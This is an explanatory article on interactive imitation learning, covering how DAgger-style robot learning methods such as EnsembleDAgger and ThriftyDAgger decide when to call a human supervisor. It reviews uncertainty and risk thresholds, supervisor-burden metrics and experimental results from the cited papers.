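# Robots that call for human help when they are uncertain

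## Why a learning robot needs to call a person

In interactive imitation learning, a robot learns a task from a person's demonstrations and continues to get that person's help while it practises or works. The robot learns a policy, a function that turns its observations (camera images, joint angles, distances) into its next action. The helper, called the expert, the teacher or the supervisor in different papers, may take over the controls for a while or only answer a question. In many of these systems, software on the robot determines when to call the helper. It estimates how uncertain the policy is, or how likely the robot is to fail, and a rule called the gate compares that estimate with a threshold. If the gate triggers too many calls, people spend their time on robots that were doing fine, and if it triggers too few, the robot continues into failures that a person would have prevented.

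### Copying a demonstration and drifting away from it

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to get a policy. A person performs the task, often by steering the robot remotely, while a computer records each observation with the action the person took. A supervised-learning algorithm then fits a function from observations to actions. These algorithms rely on the cases they are used on resembling their training data. A robot violates this assumption because its own actions determine what it observes next. Suppose a cloned driving policy steers slightly too far left. The car is now nearer the edge than the demonstrator ever drove. Because the training data has few examples from there, the next steering command is likely to be worse, taking the car even further out. Researchers call this compounding error.

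Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) give the worst case in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Suppose a task has T steps, and the policy picks a wrong action with probability ε in the states the expert visited. If mistakes did not affect later steps, the expected number of mistakes would be Tε. Because they do, it can reach T²ε. For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, that is up to 10 mistakes instead of 0.1.

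In one set of video game experiments, a policy that learned to steer a racing kart from a human player's laps kept falling off the track. More laps did not help, because they were all much alike and contained hardly any recoveries. In a Super Mario game, a policy trained to copy an expert often left the character stuck against an obstacle. The expert had always jumped from well in front of it, so the data held no example of getting unstuck.

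Robots mostly use continuous actions, such as forces and steering angles, for which the theoretical results are worse. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs tasks on which the error of any smooth, deterministic imitator grows exponentially with the length of the task, even though the physical system damps disturbances by itself. If the system may be unstable, every method that learns only from recorded expert trajectories has exponentially growing error on at least one task, unless the recordings cover a wide enough range of states.

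Some ways of avoiding this problem need no person on call. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that action chunking, in which the policy commits to a short sequence of actions before it looks again, prevents the exponential growth in errors when the system is stable on its own. For systems that aren't, adding random noise to the demonstrator's actions is enough, because the recordings then include recoveries from small disturbances. They conclude that near-optimal imitation doesn't require repeated, adaptive interaction with an expert. This removes much of the older argument for keeping a supervisor at hand during training. But the proofs assume an expert who can recover from disturbances, and the noise only explores situations close to the demonstrations, so a robot that meets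 an object or obstruction far from anything in its data still has no example to copy.

### The DAgger loop

Ross and his co-authors had a more direct remedy, which they named DAgger, for Dataset Aggregation. Most of the later methods carry its name and modify one of its steps:

1. The supervisor demonstrates the task, and the algorithm trains a first policy on the recordings.
2. The robot runs that policy and logs the states it reaches, including those it reaches through its own mistakes.
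3. For each logged state, the supervisor supplies the action that he or she would have taken there.
4. The algorithm adds these new pairs to all the data collected so far.
5. It trains a new policy on the whole collection, and the loop returns to step 2.

After the last round, the experimenter keeps the policy that did best in validation. In an optional variant, the robot takes the supervisor's action instead of the policy's with probability β at each step, and β decreases from round to round.

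With enough rounds, the expected extra cost grows like uTε instead of T²ε, where ε now measures error in the states the learner reaches. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. It is small when an expert can recover within a few steps, but when recovery is impossible it can be as large as T, which makes the guarantee no better than for cloning. In the kart game, with one lap of training per round, the policy stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds.

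The drawback is in step 3, where the supervisor labels every state. For Mario this took no human effort, because the "expert" was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. People are slower and worse at labeling. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, point out that people steer by feedback, which a driver doesn't get when turning the wheel has no effect on the car. If control switches randomly between the driver and the policy, the car seems to respond late and the driver overcorrects. In their driving experiment, DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the policy was in control more of the time, and they suspect that the human labels had deteriorated.

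### Who decides when the person steps in

In their human-gated alternative, HG-DAgger, the policy drives until the supervisor judges that the car has entered an unsafe region. The supervisor then takes over, steers back to safety without interruption, and returns control to the policy. On the test car, the supervisor took control by turning the wheel and gave it back by pressing a button. Only the recovery goes into the training data. On a simulated two-lane road with stationary cars to weave between, the policy learned faster and more steadily than with DAgger or cloning. Kelly and colleagues add in a footnote that the method does not suit domains where a person cannot quickly identify and react to danger.

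It also requires someone to watch the robot constantly. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) objects that this may be impractical in large systems, and that the supervisor has to guess how the robot will behave after the handover. *Reward-DAgger* (2026) still cites the burden of monitoring many robots as the reason to seek an alternative. In robot-gated methods, software decides when the person should take over. Some predict how far the policy's action would differ from the supervisor's, and EnsembleDAgger uses disagreement between several networks trained on the same task. Such computed measures may not agree with a person's judgement. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) argues that uncertainty thresholds in particular may not match the moments when people would step in, and that the estimates for dangerous states can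 fluctuate during training.

A robot can share control with a person instead of handing it over completely. During a correction, *BlenDAgger* (Smith, Sun and colleagues, 2026) executes a weighted mix of the robot's action and the person's. The person's share rises when the two actions diverge, when the policy is uncertain, or when the person pushes harder. On two tasks with a real arm, policies trained on these corrections beat HG-DAgger by 30 percentage points or more when running without human help. But the training data came from two of the authors, and the gains were smaller with data from 14 novices. The method also still needs a person to watch the arm and decide when to push.

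### Confidence-based autonomy

The idea that low confidence should trigger a request for help is older than DAgger. In 1996, Jeffery Clouse's "Ask for Help" framework had a program request advice when it rated all its actions about equally. Several robots of the following decade asked for demonstrations when their confidence fell below a threshold that their designers had set by hand. Chernova and Veloso computed the thresholds from the data instead in *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (2014), which first appeared in 2009 and built on their work from 2007.

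Their robot makes two checks before each action. First, the current state must be close to an earlier demonstration, within three times the average distance between neighbouring examples. Second, the classifier that picks the action must be more confident than its average on the held-out cases it got wrong near the same decision boundary. If either check fails, the robot pauses and asks for help. The teacher names one action, and the robot executes it and retrains. The robot needs the distance check because a classifier can be confident where it has no data. If the examples form a ring around an empty region, for instance, many classifiers are most confident in the middle of the ring.

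Chernova and Veloso tried this on a simulated motorway, where a car travelling at a fixed 60 miles per hour had to avoid slower traffic. All five training schemes started from the same 300 demonstrations.

| How the demonstrations came about | Demonstrations in total | Time in contact with another car, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher chose them in advance | 1,300 | 2.7% |
| Robot asked, one fixed threshold | 1,008 | 3.8% |
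| Robot asked, computed thresholds | 504 | 1.9% |
| Teacher corrected observed mistakes | 547 | 0% |
| Robot asked and teacher corrected | 703 | 0% |

The robot that learned only by asking for help needed the fewest demonstrations, but it stopped asking while it was still clipping other cars as it changed lanes. It was confident in these mistakes, so a teacher had to watch and correct them. Combining requests with corrections took about 150 more demonstrations than corrections alone, which Chernova and Veloso attribute to requests in states where the car would have done the right thing anyway. But the combination led to 188 collisions during training, compared with 278 for corrections alone. The only teacher was one of the authors, and the simulator froze during each request, whereas a real car on a motorway cannot stop to wait for an answer.

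### Two reasons to be unsure, and two kinds of help

A policy can be uncertain because it lacks data, which is called epistemic uncertainty. For example, an arm that has learned to lift mugs by the handle may be uncertain how to lift a cup without one, and a few demonstrations with such cups would fix this. A policy can also be uncertain because the right action varies for reasons that more data will not remove. Chernova and Veloso give the example of a mobile robot that finds an obstacle straight ahead with free space on both sides, where its demonstrators sometimes went left and sometimes right. More demonstrations would reproduce the split, so their robot would keep asking for help there forever, although either direction is fine. In a separate 2008 paper, they had already extended the method so that the policy could represent the choice explicitly. *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell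 and Kochenderfer, 2018) therefore targets epistemic uncertainty, as a sign that the robot is in an unfamiliar situation.

Variation that training data cannot remove is sometimes harmful. If a user asks for "the cup" and there are two on the table, no number of past demonstrations will show which one the user wants, but the robot can find out with a short question. In a takeover, the supervisor steers the robot directly, which requires a control interface and some skill but also produces new training examples. When the robot asks a clarifying question, it stays in control and needs only information from the person. Chernova and Veloso listed such questions as future work. Systems like KnowNo, in which robots plan with language models, now ask them. They set the threshold for asking with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses held-out examples to guarantee an error rate. A question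 helps only if the robot could do the task once it had the answer, so an arm that keeps dropping the cup needs a takeover instead.

### What to count

The simplest measure of a gate is its intervention rate, the number of takeovers per episode (one attempt at the task) or per time step. A low rate can mean that the robot is competent or that the gate fails to call. In their survey *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) warn that fewer interventions may save money but undermine safety when the robot doesn't get help it needs. So one has to separate false alarms, which are calls in situations the robot would have handled alone, from missed hazards, in which the robot carried on without calling and then failed or did harm. For a fixed estimate of uncertainty, a stricter threshold reduces missed hazards but increases false alarms. False alarms are harder to count because once the supervisor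 has taken over, nobody sees what the robot would have done.

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) defines two success rates. The autonomous success rate is the share of trials that the trained robot completes with no supervisor available, and the intervention-aided success rate is the share it completes with one on call. A perfect intervention-aided score means little without the number of calls, since a robot that handed over control at the first step and never took it back would score as well as its supervisor. The call counts in *ThriftyDAgger* are also incomplete, because they leave out calls made in failed episodes, which run until the time limit and would inflate the averages.

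To put a price on the calls, the same paper defines the supervisor's burden as

B = C(L + I)

where C is the expected number of context switches per episode, each a transfer of control from robot to supervisor; L is the delay that a switch causes, there and back; and I is the expected number of actions the supervisor performs per takeover. The unit is the time one action takes. The LazyDAgger paper had used a slightly different formula, which counted the two directions of a switch separately, and its example carries over. Suppose that L is 60, because the supervisor must put down other work and walk to the robot. Ten takeovers of two actions each cost 10 × 62 = 620 units, and two takeovers of ten actions cost 2 × 70 = 140, for the same 20 actions of actual help. When switches are slow, a few long takeovers are much cheaper than many short ones.

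A gate that never calls has a burden of zero, so B has to be read alongside the success rates. B also leaves out the time a person spends watching. Suppose two supervisors each step in twice, for ten actions each time. One is busy elsewhere and comes when called, for a burden of 140. The other watches the robot throughout, so L is close to zero and the burden is about 20, although this person gets nothing else done. In the ThriftyDAgger user study, ten participants supervised three simulated robots. Under the robot-gated methods, they played a card-matching game between calls. Under HG-DAgger, they had no game because the instructions were to monitor all three robots continuously, and B includes none of that monitoring.

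## EnsembleDAgger: disagreement between networks as the trigger

A robot has no reason to call for help if it is about to do what the supervisor would have done. *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) uses this idea in SafeDAgger, a method that adds a second network to predict whether the policy's action would differ too much from the supervisor's. The supervisor takes over when the network predicts too large a difference.

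The discrepancy was the squared distance between the two steering angles, each on a scale from −1 to 1. The threshold, τ, was 0.0025, which corresponds to a gap of 0.05 between the angles. At that value, roughly a fifth of the initial training examples counted as unsafe. The second network learns from recordings that contain both actions. After training, it needs only the camera image, so nobody has to supply an action for the comparison. Judging by sample images, it mostly flagged other cars and the start of sharp bends.

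Zhang and Cho tested this in a car racing simulator, where the supervisor was a rule-based program that knew the positions of all the cars. A policy trained only by cloning could not drive the test tracks reliably alone, but it drove them perfectly when the gate could hand control to the program. The program then drove 7.11% of the time on empty tracks and 10.81% in traffic. After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the policy no longer needed the program. The program had labelled only the states that the gate flagged, whereas DAgger requires a label for every state.

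A human driver, unlike a program, can't take over instantly, so in one additional run Zhang and Cho trained the gate to predict the discrepancy one second ahead. They report a similar trend.

### Two conditions for the learner to act

Menda and colleagues object that how far a robot can safely deviate depends on where it is. A steering error that is harmless in the middle of an empty road may cause a crash beside a wall, so a single τ will be too strict in some places and too loose in others. Their method, EnsembleDAgger, keeps the discrepancy condition and adds a second one, which they call doubt.

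The policy is now an ensemble, several networks that start from different random weights and learn the same task. Close to the training data, the networks all have to fit the same examples, so their outputs are similar. Further away, nothing holds them together and the outputs spread out. Doubt is the variance of these outputs. The robot executes the average output only if

‖ā − a\*‖² ≤ τ and σ² ≤ χ

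where ā is the average of the networks' actions, a\* is the supervisor's action, σ² is the variance and χ is the limit on doubt. If either condition fails, the supervisor's action goes to the motors instead.

Here is an invented example with five networks that each output a steering angle, with τ = 0.01 and χ = 0.1:

| Outputs of the five networks | Average | Variance | Supervisor's action | Squared discrepancy | Who acts |
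|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.22, 0.19, 0.21, 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.0002 | 0.25 | 0.0025 | Robot |
| 0.9, −0.4, 0.1, 0.6, −0.2 | 0.20 | 0.236 | 0.25 | 0.0025 | Supervisor |
| 0.20, 0.22, 0.19, 0.21, 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.0002 | 0.60 | 0.16 | Supervisor |

In the second row, one network would steer hard one way and another would steer the opposite way, so the average is close to the supervisor's action only by luck. The discrepancy condition alone would have let the robot continue. In the third row, the networks agree on an action that the supervisor would not take, and only the discrepancy condition can catch this.

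### The pendulum and the cheetah

To find out which condition matters more, Menda and colleagues tested each one alone. They used the true discrepancy instead of SafeDAgger's prediction of it, so prediction errors did not affect their test of the rule.

One task was to stabilise a simulated inverted pendulum, with a mathematical control law as the expert and ten networks as the learner. A strict rule will look safer than a lenient one, so before each round the researchers set χ and τ to let the learner act in the same fraction of all combinations of angle and speed. The doubt rule let the learner act in states near the training data, while the states allowed by the discrepancy rule were scattered, often in dangerous regions where the learner's output matched the expert's by chance. Under the doubt rule, the learner carried the pendulum to the edge of the familiar region before the expert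 took over. This gave it useful new examples, and it learned to stabilise the pendulum from a much larger set of starting states.

Nobody could solve for thresholds like this on a complicated robot, so "EnsembleDAgger" repeats the comparison with fixed ones. Over six rounds and 30 repetitions, the doubt rule with χ = 0.001 never let the pendulum reach a state from which the expert could not recover. The discrepancy rule had such failures with τ at both 0.1 and 0.05. There were fewer at 0.05, the stricter value, but the learner then learned less.

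The other task was HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with six joints. The expert was a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and the learner had five networks. Training ran for seven rounds, each adding one trajectory of at most 100 steps, and the researchers repeated every threshold setting 100 times. They compared the learner's score when running alone with the joint score of learner and expert during training. HalfCheetah has no defined accidents, so a high joint score served as a proxy for safety. For the same loss in the joint score, the doubt rule produced the better learner. Using both conditions raised the joint score further, as expected when the learner acts less often, but improved the learner only slightly, at one of the five settings.

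These experts were programs, which can easily supply an action at every step. EnsembleDAgger relies on this because the expert must label every state the robot visits, even when the learner is in control, and the method needs those labels to compute the discrepancy. It limits the risk the learner can take, but the supervisor still has to pay attention throughout. Menda and colleagues say that saving queries was not their aim. Biré, Kobanda and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation*, call this setup unrealistic for human experts. In a driving game, the player would have to steer continuously, even when the car is doing well, while controlling it only part of the time.

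One could drop the discrepancy condition, since the robot can compute doubt without the supervisor. The supervisor could then do something else between calls, but the robot's safety would depend entirely on how well doubt predicts danger.

### Danger in familiar places

Doubt measures how unfamiliar a state is. Menda and colleagues treat it as a sign of danger because they assume that experts keep away from states where the task can fail. Demonstrations would then cover mostly safe states, and the dangerous ones would look unfamiliar. In their conclusion, they describe an exception they call bottlenecks, where the expert must often pass close to danger to reach the goal. The robot may have plenty of examples from these places, and the networks may agree closely, but even a tiny error there can cause a collision.

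Oh and Matsubara (2024), in *Leveraging Demonstrator-perceived Precision for Safe Interactive Imitation Learning of Clearance-limited Tasks*, tested EnsembleDAgger with the doubt condition alone. In simulation, a disc half a centimetre wide had to pass through gaps of 3 cm and 1.5 cm without touching the walls, and an expert program took over when doubt was in roughly the top fifth of its range on the training data. The disc got through in 73% of the training episodes, compared with 52% when takeovers came at random. In most of the failures, the gate did not call the expert in the narrow passages and the disc hit the wall. The finished policy still succeeded in 96% of trials on its own, so in this simple task the missed hazards caused collisions during training but did little harm to what the robot learned.

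The results were worse on a real arm. Four people with robotics experience taught it to reach a shaft between obstacles and to thread a ring onto a peg with 2 mm of clearance. Doubt triggered an average of 16.5 takeovers on the shaft task and 20.3 on the ring task, yet only 41.1% and 39.8% of the training attempts succeeded. The robot often asked for help in the wrong place, near its starting position, which was unfamiliar because it varied at random, and then drove itself into the obstacles. Because many attempts ended early, it also got little practice at the later part of the task. The trained policies succeeded alone in only 42.5% of shaft tests and 55% of ring tests.

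Oh and Matsubara's remedy uses the fact that people slow down in tight spaces. They estimate from the demonstrations how slowly a person would move in each state, and multiply the robot's uncertainty by the precision this speed implies. The robot may therefore continue with much more uncertainty in open space than in a narrow gap. With the better of two versions, every training attempt on the real arm succeeded, and there were 10.5 takeovers, compared with 16 before. The method only works if demonstrators do slow down where care is needed. The four participants had practised until they could do the tasks reliably, but someone in a hurry would mislead the robot. ThriftyDAgger, by Hoque and colleagues, instead uses a separate estimate of the risk of failure.

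### Networks that are wrong together

An ensemble can also fail to flag a mistake when all its members make it. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that replace slow engineering simulations, explains that when ensemble members converge to highly correlated solutions, they produce narrow uncertainty estimates even if their shared prediction is wrong.

In the image-recognition experiments in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021), classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights were each wrong on about 68% of the test images, but two of them disagreed on only 59%. Since they agreed on 41% of the images and each was right on just 32%, they gave the same wrong answer on at least 9%. Classifiers trained on different data disagreed more, on about 70% of the images. These percentages won't carry over to robot actions,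 but they suggest that different starting weights are a weak source of variety when every network learns from the same demonstrations.

More variety wouldn't help if the relevant fact were missing from all the data. Suppose a robot has learned to carry cups from demonstrations with empty ones, and its camera can't see inside them. Given a full cup of coffee, every network will output the usual quick movement, so doubt will be low and the robot will spill the coffee. The discrepancy condition would catch this, but only if a supervisor supplies actions all the time.

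### When two actions are both right

Menda and colleagues also assume that the expert usually acts the same way in a given state. In Chernova and Veloso's example, where demonstrators passed an obstacle on either side, the ensemble's behavior depends on the kind of network.

The networks in the EnsembleDAgger experiments minimise squared error, which pulls each one towards the average of the demonstrated actions. If half the demonstrations turn left around an obstacle and half turn right, that average is straight ahead. All the networks could then choose to drive into the obstacle, with very little variance between them. Newer policies can represent several options and pick one. In an ensemble of such policies, some members go left and others right, so the variance is high even though either action would be fine. With a fixed threshold χ, the robot then calls for help unnecessarily every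 time it reaches the obstacle.

In *Diff-DAgger*, Lee, Kang and Kuo (2024) found a further problem with setting the threshold from the training data. They used an ensemble of five diffusion policies, which generate a sequence of movements by gradually removing noise from random numbers, to control a simulated robot that pushed a T-shaped block to a target position. They let the robot work alone in 100 episodes to see whether high variance coincided with failure. In one version, all the demonstrations came from an expert program that tended to rotate the block anticlockwise. In the other, half came from a second program that tended to rotate it clockwise.

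| | One expert | Two experts |
|---|---|---|
| Failing episodes in which the ensemble would have called | 100% | 29% |
| Successful episodes in which it would have called | 89% | 10% |

With one expert, the gate was nearly useless because it called for help in almost every episode. With two, it missed most of the robot's failures. Lee and colleagues think the variance was already high on the training data, where the two experts disagreed, and that this made the ensemble insensitive to unfamiliar states. But the number of experts wasn't the only difference between the versions, because they also changed the gate's settings. With one expert, the robot called as soon as the variance exceeded the 99th percentile of the training values for a single step. With two, the variance had to exceed the 90th percentile twice in a row. The lower limit makes calls more likely, but requiring two in a row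 makes them less likely. Reward-DAgger, a later method, monitors the robot's progress on the task instead of the policy's uncertainty.

### A threshold taken from human takeovers

Menda and colleagues offered no method for choosing τ and χ. In HG-DAgger, Kelly and colleagues set the doubt limit using the driver's takeovers. They represented the driving policy as an ensemble, recorded its doubt at each takeover, and averaged the last quarter of these values to get the limit. If there were eight takeovers and the doubt at the last two was 0.3 and 0.2, for instance, the limit would be 0.25. They ignored the earlier takeovers because those happened with less-trained policies, which behaved less like the finished one.

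To check the threshold, EnsembleDAgger started the finished policy in two groups of simulated road situations, one with doubt below the threshold and one with doubt above it. It limited both groups to the same moderate range of positions, headings and speeds, so that the high-doubt group did not consist of hopeless cases.

| Doubt at the start | Collisions per km | Road departures per km | Average time off the road |
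|---|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 s |
| Above the threshold | 7.5 | 12.1 | 3.7 s |

Doubt was clearly related to danger in this task, but low doubt doesn't mean that the car can safely be left alone, because a collision every 1.6 km or so is still far too many. Kelly and colleagues also mapped the road around the car for a policy trained on their test vehicle, marking each point as safe or unsafe according to the doubt threshold. Across 40 random arrangements of obstacles, the learned threshold was close to the best possible for telling free space from obstacles and the area off the road. Raising it by a fairly small factor made dangerous areas count as safe, and lowering it marked too much of the road as dangerous.

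They used the threshold only to evaluate the policy, and planned to let it hand over control automatically in future work. Such a gate would not have triggered at some of the takeovers used to compute its threshold, because the threshold is the average of the recorded values and some of them fall below it unless all are equal. The doubt was also recorded when the driver reacted, which may be later than when help would have been most useful.

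### Blending instead of switching

All these gates transfer control in one step, which can itself be dangerous if the robot is moving fast or balancing. Kobayashi (2026), in *CubeDAgger*, points out that a person may respond late to the switch, and that the sudden change of command can make a robot unstable. His method changes EnsembleDAgger in three ways:

- During training, a penalty keeps the networks' distance from the expert's action within a band set by the doubt threshold. They may not all collapse onto the expert's action, and none may stray beyond the threshold.
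- As in BlenDAgger, the robot executes a compromise between the two sides, with more weight on the expert's action when the networks are uncertain or far from it.
- The robot adds noise to its own actions in order to visit more varied states, but the noise drifts slowly instead of jittering.

The penalty is meant to make it easier to choose a threshold in advance, when nobody knows how much the networks will disagree. But it acts on the training data, so it does not guarantee that the networks will disagree in a new situation. Kobayashi's ten networks also share every layer except the last, which saves computation but makes them more likely to make the same mistakes.

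He compared the methods on three simulated robots with 21 random seeds each: an arm pushing an object, a six-legged walker, and a HalfCheetah that runs on its head. He measured how well the robot performed while collecting data and how well the trained policy coped with random disturbances. EnsembleDAgger's policies were robust when the discrepancy limit was loose, but performance dropped sharply during training. A tight limit kept performance high, but the robot explored too little to become robust. CubeDAgger's policies were more robust than those from the loose setting, and performance dropped less during training.

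The difference was easier to see when the expert was a person. A four-legged robot had to scoop up three balls with a net fixed under its body, while the person watched through its camera and steered with a hand controller. Under EnsembleDAgger, the learner took control early and made mistakes. The person exaggerated commands to exceed the discrepancy limit and regain control, but once control switched back, the robot followed the exaggerated commands and hit the walls. A version of CubeDAgger with jittery noise shook the camera image so much that the person got motion sickness. Kobayashi stopped both after one trial because of the burden on the person.

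He completed three trials with the full method, each with 30 minutes of interaction. The person had to steer throughout because the compromise needs an expert action at every step, so the method improved comfort and stability but didn't free up the person's time. Afterwards, the trained policies scooped up all three balls without help in 8 of 15 attempts. In most of the failures, they got two balls, and the net hid the last one from the camera.

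## ThriftyDAgger: novelty, risk and a budget for interruptions

SafeDAgger predicts the gap between the robot's action and the supervisor's, and uses the same threshold to call the supervisor and to return control to the robot. If the gap hovers around that threshold, control switches back and forth, repeatedly interrupting the supervisor. LazyDAgger (2021) reduces the switching by making it harder for the robot to regain control.

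Suppose the gap over six steps is 0.010, 0.016, 0.012, 0.017, 0.009 and 0.003, and the threshold is 0.015. With SafeDAgger, the robot calls the supervisor at step 2, resumes control at step 3, calls again at step 4 and resumes at step 5. With LazyDAgger, it also calls at step 2, but it can resume only once the gap falls below a second, lower threshold. If the second threshold is a quarter of the first, as in a later comparison by Hoque and colleagues, the supervisor keeps control until step 6. The supervisor is interrupted once instead of twice, and the robot gets a longer stretch of correct driving to learn from. Many thermostats also use two thresholds, turning the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 so that the boiler doesn't start and stop every few seconds.

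LazyDAgger also makes two smaller changes. While the supervisor steers, it compares the two actions directly instead of relying on a network's prediction of the gap, and it adds noise to the supervisor's actions so that the recordings cover more states. On three simulated control tasks, LazyDAgger needed 60% fewer switches than SafeDAgger on average, with no loss in performance.

### Unfamiliar states and risky ones

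LazyDAgger still calls for help based on the gap between two actions. Hoque and colleagues dropped this criterion in ThriftyDAgger, published later the same year, because a gap that is harmless in one place can be dangerous in another, an objection Menda and colleagues had already raised. ThriftyDAgger instead estimates how unfamiliar a state is and how likely the robot is to fail from there. It needs the second estimate because novelty alone would miss bottlenecks, which are familiar but leave little room for error.

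ThriftyDAgger measures novelty by the variance across an ensemble of five networks, as EnsembleDAgger does. An action has several components, such as movement in each direction, so the software computes the variance of each component and averages them. Each network trains on its own random sample of the supervisor's data, drawn with replacement. This makes the networks differ a little more than different starting weights alone would, although they still depend on the same demonstrations.

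For risk, a further network learns a value Q(s, a), the estimated chance that the robot will eventually complete the task if it takes action a in state s and then follows its own policy. During training, the target for this value is

Q(s, a) = 1 if s is a goal state, and otherwise γ · Q(s′, π(s′))

where s′ is the next state, π(s′) is the robot's own action there, and γ is a discount slightly below 1. Risk is then

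Risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a)

The rule spreads information about success backwards from the goal, one step at a time. Hoque and colleagues set γ to 0.9999, so the discount hardly matters in a short task. If the robot succeeds from some state in eight out of ten attempts, and each success takes 50 steps, the correct Q is 0.8 × 0.9999⁵⁰, or about 0.796, and the risk is about 0.204.

Training the network requires specifying which states count as success and collecting examples of the robot succeeding and failing. In the main simulation, the robot therefore ran ten test episodes alone after every 2,000 training steps. Failures are harmless in simulation, but *Reward-DAgger* argues that collecting them may be undesirable or infeasible where safety is critical.

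### When to call and when to hand back

The robot calls the supervisor if either estimate is too high:

Novelty(s) > δ_h or Risk(s, π(s)) > β_h

It takes control back only if two other conditions both hold:

‖π(s) − a\*‖² < δ_r and Risk(s, π(s)) < β_r

where a\* is the supervisor's action. Novelty has to trigger a call regardless of risk because the risk network cannot be trusted far from its training data. On the way back, the software can replace novelty with the actual gap between the two actions, since the supervisor is now supplying one at every step.

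As in LazyDAgger, the conditions for returning control to the robot are stricter than those for calling the supervisor, which makes takeovers longer. The limit β_r is the median risk of the states the robot has visited, so the supervisor has to bring the robot to a state that looks safer than half of them. The gap between the robot's and the supervisor's actions also has to fall below δ_r, the average gap in the states the supervisor has visited.

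### A budget for calls

Menda and colleagues left the choice of thresholds open, and SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger need manual tuning. In ThriftyDAgger, the user specifies a budget α_h, the share of time steps at which the robot may ask for help. With α_h = 0.01, the software sets the risk threshold β_h so that 1% of the states the robot has visited have a risk above it, and sets the novelty threshold δ_h so that 1% have a novelty above it. It recalculates all the thresholds after each episode.

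With a 1% limit for novelty and another for risk, the robot can exceed a total budget of 1%. If it has visited 10,000 states, 100 exceed the novelty limit and 100 exceed the risk limit. The robot would call for help in 1% of the states if these are the same ones, but in 2% if they are all different. In their main experiment, Hoque and colleagues measured 1.15% novelty switches and 0.79% risk switches. They describe each as approximately within the budget, but the total is 1.94%, nearly twice the budget. The rate calculated from their training totals is lower but still over budget, at 84 switches in 5,847 steps under robot control, or 1.4%. Setting each limit at 0.5% would keep the total within 1% of the recorded states.

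The budget also limits only how often the robot calls, not how long the supervisor then has to steer, so "1%" is not the share of the supervisor's working time it takes up. During those 10,000 steps of training, the supervisor controlled the robot for 4,153 steps, or 42% of the time. Hoque and colleagues justify a budget for calls by assuming that switching burdens the supervisor more than steering does.

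Because the limits are percentiles, they do not correspond to any fixed level of danger. A robot that has nearly mastered its task still has a riskiest 1% of states, and calls there would mostly be false alarms. A robot that performs poorly may be heading for failure in a fifth of its states, but the same budget allows far fewer calls. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* objects that a rate set in advance does not adapt as the robot becomes proficient. Hoque and colleagues suggest that α_h could vary with the supply of help, such as by lowering it at night, when fewer operators are available, though the robot would then take more risks at night.

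### Threading a ring onto a cylinder

In the main test, from 2021, a simulated arm had to pick up a ring from a random position and place it over a cylinder. The policy received the joint angles and the ring's position, not camera images. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 256 units each. All the interactive methods started from the same 30 demonstrations and then trained for 10,000 steps, in episodes of up to 175 steps. During takeovers, a person steered with a keyboard, and the simulation paused until the next key press. A policy trained only by cloning got 45 demonstrations to make up for the lack of interventions.

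Afterwards, Hoque and colleagues tested each policy in 100 trials without a supervisor and in 20 with one on call. The table also gives the average numbers of switches and human actions per successful training episode.

| Method | Switches | Human actions | Success alone | Success with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | – | – | 24/100 | – |
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24/100 | 17/20 |
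| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48/100 | 11/20 |
| HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57/100 | 20/20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73/100 | 20/20 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 0.99 | 7.8 | 49/100 | 18/20 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 0.79 | 35.1 | 49/100 | 12/20 |

When run without human help, ThriftyDAgger's policy performed best, ahead even of the policy from HG-DAgger, in which the person chose when to step in. Hoque and colleagues conclude that ThriftyDAgger's requests for help were at least as informative as a person's own choices. Some of the advantage may come from having more data, since its supervisor supplied 4,153 actions during training, compared with 1,705 under HG-DAgger. But quantity can't be the whole explanation. SafeDAgger's supervisor supplied 1,540 actions, and its policy still did no better than behavior cloning. The version of ThriftyDAgger that didn't use novelty received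 2,555 and did worse than HG-DAgger.

On a second simulated task, stacking one block on another, HG-DAgger succeeded in 56 of 100 attempts and ThriftyDAgger in 52. HG-DAgger also needed fewer human actions during training, about 2,900 compared with 4,200 for ThriftyDAgger. LazyDAgger succeeded in 40 attempts and SafeDAgger in 3.

### Failures with a supervisor on call

When an attempt fails even though the robot could have called for help, the gate has probably missed a hazard. By this measure, SafeDAgger missed a hazard in 3 of 20 attempts at the ring task, LazyDAgger in 9 and ThriftyDAgger in none. These counts are approximate, because the robot may instead have called too late, taken control back too early or run out of time, and hazards it survived by luck aren't counted. The sample is also small. A gate with a 10% failure rate would still have a 12% chance of no failures in 20 attempts.

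Help made little difference to LazyDAgger's success rate. Its policy succeeded in 48% of attempts alone and 55% with a supervisor available, although it called for help 30 times in the 20 attempts with a supervisor. Most of the calls evidently came when help did not prevent the failure. SafeDAgger's weaker policy improved from 24% alone to 85% with a supervisor, but it made 81 calls. LazyDAgger's longer takeovers had reduced switching and improved the policy, but the predicted gap between actions remained a poor guide to when this robot needed help.

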